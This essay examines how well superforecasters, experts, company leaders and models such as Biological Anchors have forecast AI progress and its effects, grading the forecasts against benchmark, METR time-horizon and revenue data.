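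Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts on both AI and climate technology, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Which group looks more accurate overall therefore depends on how many questions cover each subject.

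Overall, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks these methods did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

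Combining the forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. In Tetlock's older data, averaging also helped most at 25 years, probably because individual guesses that far ahead contain a lot of random error, which averaging cancels out.

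### What a zero correlation can show

The researchers also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their beliefs about 2100. The correlation was close to zero for every long-range risk they examined, so people who expected disaster were about as accurate as people who didn't.

In this tournament, the superforecasters didn't have a better record than the experts, and the more accurate participants didn't lean towards either group's estimate of AI risk. This undermines a common argument for preferring the superforecasters' 1 percent to the experts' 6 percent, which is that superforecasters have better track records. Anyone who thinks either estimate is closer to the truth needs to give another reason.

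But the result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over long periods. Testing that would require comparing short-range accuracy with long-range accuracy, and nobody knows yet who is accurate about 2100, so researchers have correlated short-range accuracy with beliefs about AI risk instead. If skill does carry over but the evidence available in 2022 didn't settle how dangerous AI is, skilled forecasters would disagree with one another and the correlation would still be zero.

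The accuracy scores may also be too noisy to reveal a relationship. In general:

Observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from lasting skill rather than luck. Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief in AI risk is −0.3, so that better forecasters worry somewhat less, and the reliability is 0.25. The observed correlation will then be around −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15. With about 100 forecasters, luck alone often produces correlations of up to 0.2 in either direction, so researchers could easily miss this one. Measuring forecasters' beliefs about 2100 perfectly would not solve the problem, because the noise is in their skill scores.

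The 38 questions also provide less information than 38 independent questions would. Rethink Priorities warns that forecasts made at the same time can share errors, since one event, such as the pandemic, can make many of them wrong at once. If the errors on the 38 questions have an average correlation of only 0.1, the questions provide about as much information as 8 independent ones (38 ÷ (1 + 37 × 0.1)).

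Beliefs about 2100 are also hard to measure. In a related survey of the public, people who expressed the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in a million", gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who have more practice with probabilities, but a commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* criticizes the tournament's long-range forecasts because they "read more like opinion polls". That seems fair for the extinction figures, but less so for questions about 2030.

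Finally, the 6 percent may not reflect what experts in these fields generally believe. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

### Scoring forecasters before the outcome

One proposed remedy, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of capable forecasters will say about the same question, so organisers can reward them as soon as both groups have answered. If the groups can't communicate, the most obvious way to match the other group's answer is to work out the truth, since its members are trying to do the same. Ezra Karger and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on questions whose answers could be checked, and found that it produced forecasts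 about as accurate as those from people rewarded for being right.

Reciprocal scoring works less well when someone knows something the others don't. Suppose a participant in 2022 privately gave AI a 30 percent chance of an olympiad gold by 2025, but realised the superforecasters would say about 2 percent. This person would score best by writing 2 percent, and a useful warning would be lost. The tournament reduced this problem by asking people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of others'. Those who predicted others best gave lower estimates of every risk. They might have understood the arguments better, or only held more typical views. The olympiad result shows that the typical view can be badly wrong.

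Another approach is to find questions that resolve soon and bear on the distant one. Say a forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 percent. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI systems will be doing most AI research by 2030. If they are, she will raise her estimate to 13 percent, and if they aren't, she will lower it to 3 percent (0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 3 = 6). Her estimate should have moved by 2030, long before anyone can check whether it was right. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Conditional Trees*, a case study in generating informative questions of this kind about AI risk.

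But if a sceptic also gives that development a 30 percent chance, we can't tell from the result in 2030 which of them is the better forecaster. Such a question can change people's minds, but it can't settle whose judgement to trust unless they also disagree about the near future. Participants in the tournament mostly agreed about it. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes its finding of "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least concerned about AI.

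The groups do disagree on one of the 2030 questions, which is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, so both forecasts will look similarly terrible. For rare but important events, Tetlock and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring, which takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The superforecasters would then score 4.6 and the experts 2.4, and lower scores are better under both rules. Logarithmic scoring gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster as nearly impossible.

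### A standing panel

Researchers can also survey the same people for years, so that more of their forecasts resolve. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one such panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in mid-2025 and plans to survey monthly for three years. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions about AI in science. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and think tank staff. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first survey for the first time, which lets it track how panelists' forecasts change.

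AI progress has already exceeded many of the panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the median expert's forecast for a test of hard programming problems. The other comparisons below come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), by Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI.

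| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Score on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
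| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd also gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the prize problems. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd chose the comparisons and graded himself, so they aren't a score for the whole panel, but they suggest that panelists predicted AI's economic effects much better than its capabilities.

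Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better. The superforecasters had earned their reputation largely on questions about world politics, over periods similar in length to those of the AI forecasts. Their skill evidently didn't carry over fully to a new subject at a similar horizon, so readers have little reason to assume that it carries over to a new subject thirty years ahead.

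Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten think all these misses might be a single piece of bad luck, since AI's abilities tend to improve together and even events that a good forecaster gives a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty. If so, superforecasters could still forecast well in the coming years. This explanation was more plausible after the tournament than after LEAP, because people who joined LEAP in 2025 had already seen AI progress beat expectations and most still forecast too little of it. Todd says his forecasts improved once he stopped expecting progress to slow to its earlier rate. Repeated surveys can test for this kind of learning.

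Researchers may be able to study long-range skill more quickly by using AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and describes an ideal experiment in which researchers remove all information about modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast what came next. Versions of a model with no information from after 1990, for example, could answer thousands of questions about 1991 and 2015 in an afternoon, and researchers could see whether the versions that did best over one year also did best over 25. Researchers would have to make sure that the training text contained no later information, and the results might not hold for people.

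## Grading the AI forecasts made since 2020

Most of the AI forecasts that anyone can score today looked only a year or two ahead, but people on both sides cite them when they argue about 2040. One of the earliest sets comes from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. In August 2021 he offered prizes to forecasters on the platform Hypermind for predicting AI's best scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

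| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, and they gave almost no chance of a score that high in 2022. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain some of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record whose members faced no such limit. They gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50 percent by 2026.

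The grade for the MATH forecast also depended on the timing of one result. The previous record was about 7 percent, and the forecast was 12.7 percent. A result of 50.3 percent came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have been too high, and someone grading only that deadline could have concluded that the forecasters expected too much progress. The score a year later was 69.6 percent, so they had in fact expected too little.

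Later forecasts of benchmark scores were better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that his forecasts and Metaculus's for June 2023 were close, while Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU. The website AI Digest then asked 421 people to predict scores for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast was almost exactly right on the mathematics test FrontierMath (40 percent, against 40.7), 7 points too high on a programming benchmark, and 20 points too low on a set of hacking challenges. Some respondents had an advantage because a new OpenAI model had already raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent.

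The half of these respondents who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-range accuracy didn't favour either view of the longer term. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think the scores are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

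### A scenario graded by its authors

*AI 2027*, which five researchers at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It includes many figures that readers can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 they thought 75 percent was closer, and their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of roughly 70 to 90 percent.

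A simple way to calculate pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed for a change by the time the change actually took. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and $500 billion in October, about six months later. The pace for valuation was therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about a third of the scenario's. However, OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

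Anyone combining such figures must decide how to weight them. If seven predictions about computing power are each on 90 percent of the expected pace, and one about programmers' productivity is on 20 percent, the average of the eight predictions is (7 × 90 + 20) ÷ 8, or about 81 percent. The average of the two categories is (90 + 20) ÷ 2, or 55 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo had a similar problem because seven of their 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging by category gave between 58 and 66 percent, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

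They preferred the category figure because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power goes into it. That choice is reasonable, and it made their own scenario look worse. But counting every prediction equally would have been just as defensible, and a reader who saw only one figure would not know how much the choice mattered.

Forecasters who grade themselves make other choices that can change the result. The graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error, so Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI's progress on long coding tasks with both the published curve and one that their model supported. Progress was 66 percent as fast as the published curve predicted and 104 percent as fast as the other curve predicted. Readers in April 2025 had seen only the erroneous graph, so there is a good case for treating it as the forecast.

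The forecasters' worst category score was 17 percent. The scenario had estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, and later evidence persuaded the forecasters that this estimate of "uplift" was too high. In a reply published by the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of them said that this revision was the main reason for the low score. Uplift had grown during 2025, but the new estimate for the end of the year was only about as high as the old estimate for the beginning.

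The August update also left out some older predictions. Removing the predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slow, would tend to raise the average. Removing the older predictions about computing power, which were mostly on pace, would tend to lower it. The change from 65 percent to 70–90 percent therefore doesn't by itself show that AI progress sped up.

The scenario's qualitative predictions are harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of them on pace, but admitted that one, about how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it. The scenario put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most 2 months. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* said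 that nobody can properly grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (that it reliably has the goals its developers intended) until something goes wrong.

Lifland and Kokotajlo disclosed nearly all of these choices and published a spreadsheet, which is more than most forecasters do. The State of AI Report, which also grades its own annual predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses between 2018 and 2025, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. An outside grader can be more independent. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the other four as undecided.

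Progress can also lag the scenario in *AI 2027* without lagging its authors' forecasts. The scenario described the path they thought most likely, but their median dates were later because they saw more room for delay than for faster progress. Lifland's median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030.

AI's contribution to AI research went from the weakest category of the *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026 to possibly one of its strongest by November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put this several months ahead of the scenario. He added that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up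 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration.

### Extending METR's trend

METR also measured the best-known trend in AI capabilities. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then tested AI models on 170 tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

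Kwa and colleagues expected that, if the trend continued and also applied to real work, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months per doubling, which gives a date in the second half of 2029.

Progress has been much faster so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have doubled three times in the 21 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, to about 6.7 hours. At the new rate, AI would reach 167 hours around September 2027, more than a year before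 the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

The 2025 paper reported that the trend might have sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives the paper's faster rate as one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. A four-month doubling time would have predicted about 32 hours by November 2026, close to the actual figure. The paper's headline forecast was therefore too slow, but its faster alternative was about right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) obscures this by giving the original doubling time as four months, which would mean that the trend had hardly changed.

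The speed-up is clear, but its exact size is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks in January, and this alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The best models are hard to measure because they can do nearly all the tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

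### Researchers, company leaders and sceptics

Todd's October 2026 comparison found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about progress over the previous 18 months. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he gave, but he greatly underestimated AI in the other two. For example, he expected a score of 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, but AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when the evidence is unclear, but it guarantees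 an underestimate if the new trend continues.

The largest error Todd reports was in a long-range forecast. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026.

Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison partly because they usually expect rapid progress, and AI progressed rapidly during these 18 months. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. Todd's rule also can't be safely extended to long horizons. If a development predicted to take ten years could take up to three times as long, the forecast would cover anything from 10 to 30 years.

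Prominent forecasters look much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, four of them as misses. The only success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But the Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, so Todd's measure of delay is more informative.

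Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading. AI has since solved mathematics problems that the best mathematicians had been unable to solve, but it is still worse than people at some kinds of judgement. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

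Sam Altman's forecast is harder to grade. Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. The Ledger marks this as missed. Yet *AI 2027* made a similar prediction, that AI agents would work more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged it fairly accurate. They pointed out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. Altman was right if joining the workforce means doing useful work for pay, but wrong if it means replacing a typical office worker.

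Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists has clearly failed as a forecast about jobs. Dario Amodei's statement about AI writing 90 percent of code also failed as stated, though within Anthropic it seems to have come true months late. Observer (2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to 12 months, a period that is nearly over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that in October its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success rate was 25 percent across tasks in writing the code that runs models for users. Anthropic's agents may do better, but Amodei's January forecast looks unlikely to be a clear success by January 2027.

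Sceptics' forecasts should be graded the same way, although they rarely include dates, and a claim that AI will "never" do something can be proved wrong but not right. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark in 2021, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what AI could do, but a year later AI could solve half of them.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, has made claims that are easier to check. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make major advances in mathematics, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so Marcus was wrong.

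After METR's paper, a forecast circulated that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest" cognitive tasks that take over an hour. Marcus did better on this one, dismissing it as implausible in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025). In March 2026, shortly before the deadline, OpenAI's agents completed only 23 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. The forecast required only "a reasonable job", which is a lower standard than completing a task alone, and it also covered tasks of one to two hours, but it still looks premature on this evidence. By October it was much closer to coming true.

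People who take rapid AI progress seriously have also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that this prediction seemed to have been proved wrong by the summer, although the case was less clear when she checked. Her forecast of AI's time horizon already looked too low by early March.

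### Capability and its effects

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but that the predicted transformation of the world, including growth and job losses, hasn't followed. Todd agrees that neither had appeared on a large scale by October 2026. *AI 2027* placed the start of economic disruption in late 2026.

An earlier Metaculus tournament showed the same split between capability and effects. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other measures, though economic ones by less. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. Only about 0.6 percent did. Some of the respondents with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to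 alarm the public.

Revenue is the main exception. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Customers evidently find AI useful. But the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning by July is only about a third of 1 percent of the American economy, so AI revenue can far exceed the forecasts without much effect on growth.

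One explanation for the small effects is that AI can already do a great deal, but organisations take years to make use of it. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that even record-breaking models won't by themselves persuade companies to hand over work. Observer estimates that the AI already in use would take more than a decade to have its full effect, even if no better models appeared. Electricity spread through factories similarly slowly, but the estimate is a guess. Observer also cites the 5.7 percent unemployment rate among recent American graduates in late 2025, which was above the overall rate, as a sign that AI is already replacing junior staff. But recent graduates already had higher unemployment than other workers before ChatGPT came out.

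The other explanation is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they don't involve working with other people. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people, and argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, compared the benchmark trend with data on real work inside AI companies. Naam calculated that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long.

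Much of this gap may come from whose time the researchers measured. When METR tested some of its own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio applied to its main results, a task that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so the two sets of figures roughly agree at that success rate. The gap is larger at an 80 percent success rate, and that rate matters more to a company that can't check everything its AI does.

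Naam also argues that AI is improving far more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt this:

| Length of task for a person | Agents' success, March 2026 | Agents' success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents' success rate fell by 11 percentage points when task length doubled. If it fell by the same amount with another doubling, agents would complete about 24 percent of tasks lasting 8 to 16 hours, roughly their March success rate on tasks a quarter as long. The task length they could handle at that success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months, about the same pace as METR's trend. Naam's comparison used an 80 percent success rate and covered only June to October, so AI may be getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming reliable at short ones.

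OpenAI is a useful test of the two explanations because slow adoption can hardly be the problem there. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. Agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so limited capability must account for part of the gap between benchmarks and economic effects. But these researchers said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Most companies use AI far less than OpenAI does, so slow diffusion could also explain much of the gap.

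## Testing the reasoning and the model behind a forecast

Most people who give a date for AGI have no long-range track record, good or bad. A reader can still examine their argument. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, begin by sorting predictions into four types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 |
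| Scenario | If someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to copy and run, mass unemployment will follow |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it |
| General claim about the field | Nobody can build AI without a new theory of knowledge |

The next step is to ask what supports the prediction. A causal model predicts an outcome from its causes, as models in physics do using momentum and energy. A non-causal model, such as Moore's law, extends a pattern without explaining it. Someone who takes the outside view expects the case to turn out as similar cases did. The other three kinds of support are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Most predictions combine several of these.

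What a reader should check depends on what supports the forecast. If the support is expert judgement, for example, it matters whether the experts quickly find out when they are wrong, and people who predict AGI don't. For predictions by non-experts, Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the same prediction would be as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber.

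### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference was a plan for ten men to spend two months finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Its organisers expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. Their forecast was based mainly on the judgement of very good experts, including Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced computer.

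Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers were also taking the outside view without saying so. They had often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and improving it, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Rochester's computer had only 73,728 bits of memory, so they were also assuming that a machine could do without most of the brain's processing. Nobody could have disproved these assumptions in 1955, but writing them down would have shown how much depended on them.

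In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a paper for RAND. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that the ambiguity of language and the importance of context would be serious obstacles, although he had no background in computing and was contradicting the people who built the machines. But he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limits and that intelligent machines would need to be something other than digital computers.

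Armstrong and colleagues write that, by any reasonable standard, the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable than Dreyfus's, but Dreyfus's turned out better. Two famous cases can't show how often outsiders beat experts, but they suggest that sorting a prediction this way is more useful for finding its weak points than for deciding whom to believe. Armstrong and colleagues' main advice is to trust models that break a problem into parts over anyone's overall impression. The best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s used such a model.

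### How Biological Anchors produced a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report known as Biological Anchors. It estimated when people would build "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, went through the method in a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. In outline, Cotra estimated:

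1. How much computation the human brain does
2. How much computation it would take to train an AI that does as much, using the methods of 2020
3. How quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount
4. How quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend on it

The forecast date is when developers can afford a large enough training run.

The second estimate was the hardest. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses, called "anchors", most of them based on biology. One was the computation done by the brains of all the animals in the evolution leading to humans. Others were based on the human brain and differed in whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds or years.

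The rest is division, using logarithms. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Suppose that AGI would need 10^35, or a trillion times as many. "Effective computation" is the amount of computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then:

Years needed = log(10^35 ÷ 10^23) ÷ log(g) = 12 ÷ log(g)

If g is 2.5, this gives 30 years, or 2050. Cotra used a range of requirements, let the growth rate change over time, and got a median of about 2053.

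Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson's best guess was that training an AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective computation as training one to do 20 percent of them. The model's median time to cross that gap was only three years. Adding the feedback loop moved the median date for AGI to 2043.

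### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander looked for the reason that even 2043 now seemed late to him. He relied on a 2025 report card in which John Crox used data from the research group Epoch AI to assess Davidson's model.

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, which is impressive given how few people foresaw the boom in data centres. They overlooked the possibility that companies might train each model for longer. Their largest error was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200 percent. Alexander writes that they expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, but it grew 10.7-fold.

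The simple formula shows roughly how much each error matters. Dividing the totals by the gains from algorithms gives growth in physical computation of 2.8-fold in the forecasts and 3.6-fold in reality.

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth in effective computation | Years for a trillionfold increase | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Physical computation only | 4.6-fold | 18.0 | 2038 |
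| Algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13.0 | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

The date in the first row is earlier than Cotra's 2053 mainly because she expected spending growth to slow. Correcting the algorithms alone makes the date about eight and a half years earlier, and correcting physical computation alone makes it about three and a half years earlier.

Cotra took the figure for algorithms mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The amount had halved about every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of about 70 percent a year. Cotra used a lower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on something as broad as transformative AI. With the paper's own rate, the date in the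 table would be 2038 instead of 2042, so her adjustment accounts for a little under half of the error from algorithms, and the paper's rate accounts for the rest. Researchers later found that algorithms seem to improve about ten times faster on some tasks than on others, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and that many of them would want to change her figure.

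The estimate of what AGI requires was also important, although Alexander plays it down. He says Crox got a date of 2030 by putting Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's model. But Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* reports the effect of two separate changes on the date when AI could do all economically valuable tasks:

| Change to Davidson's model | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective computation | Late 2034 |
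| Lower requirement for AGI | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate, 2030, is an average over faster and slower scenarios. Crox lowered the average requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, which moved the date by eight years, more than the growth figures did. Alexander thinks the anchors hardly matter because the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing them barely changes the average. That may be true, but it doesn't apply to a change in the whole average. In the simple formula, each tenfold cut in the requirement brings the date forward by 1.8 years if effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7-fold.

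The new requirement is also much less certain than the growth figures. Crox guessed that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, but thought anything from 1 to 10 percent was reasonable. Crox then used Davidson's curve to work out how much more computation it would take to automate everything. In the most aggressive scenario, AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which hasn't happened, while the most conservative one puts this at about 2036.

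### Right about the drivers, wrong about the date

Alexander thinks Cotra's premises held up well. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, and progress was smooth enough to measure. But growth compounds, so a model can describe the causes of progress correctly and still miss the date by twenty years because one growth rate is wrong. A convincing structure is therefore, by itself, little reason to trust the model's date.

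This also applies to the corrected model. AGI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet check the forecast date itself. Crox and Alexander checked the inputs against data, but 2053 looks implausible mainly because the corrected inputs and most current forecasts suggest an earlier date. If progress stalled for twenty years, 2053 would look more plausible again.

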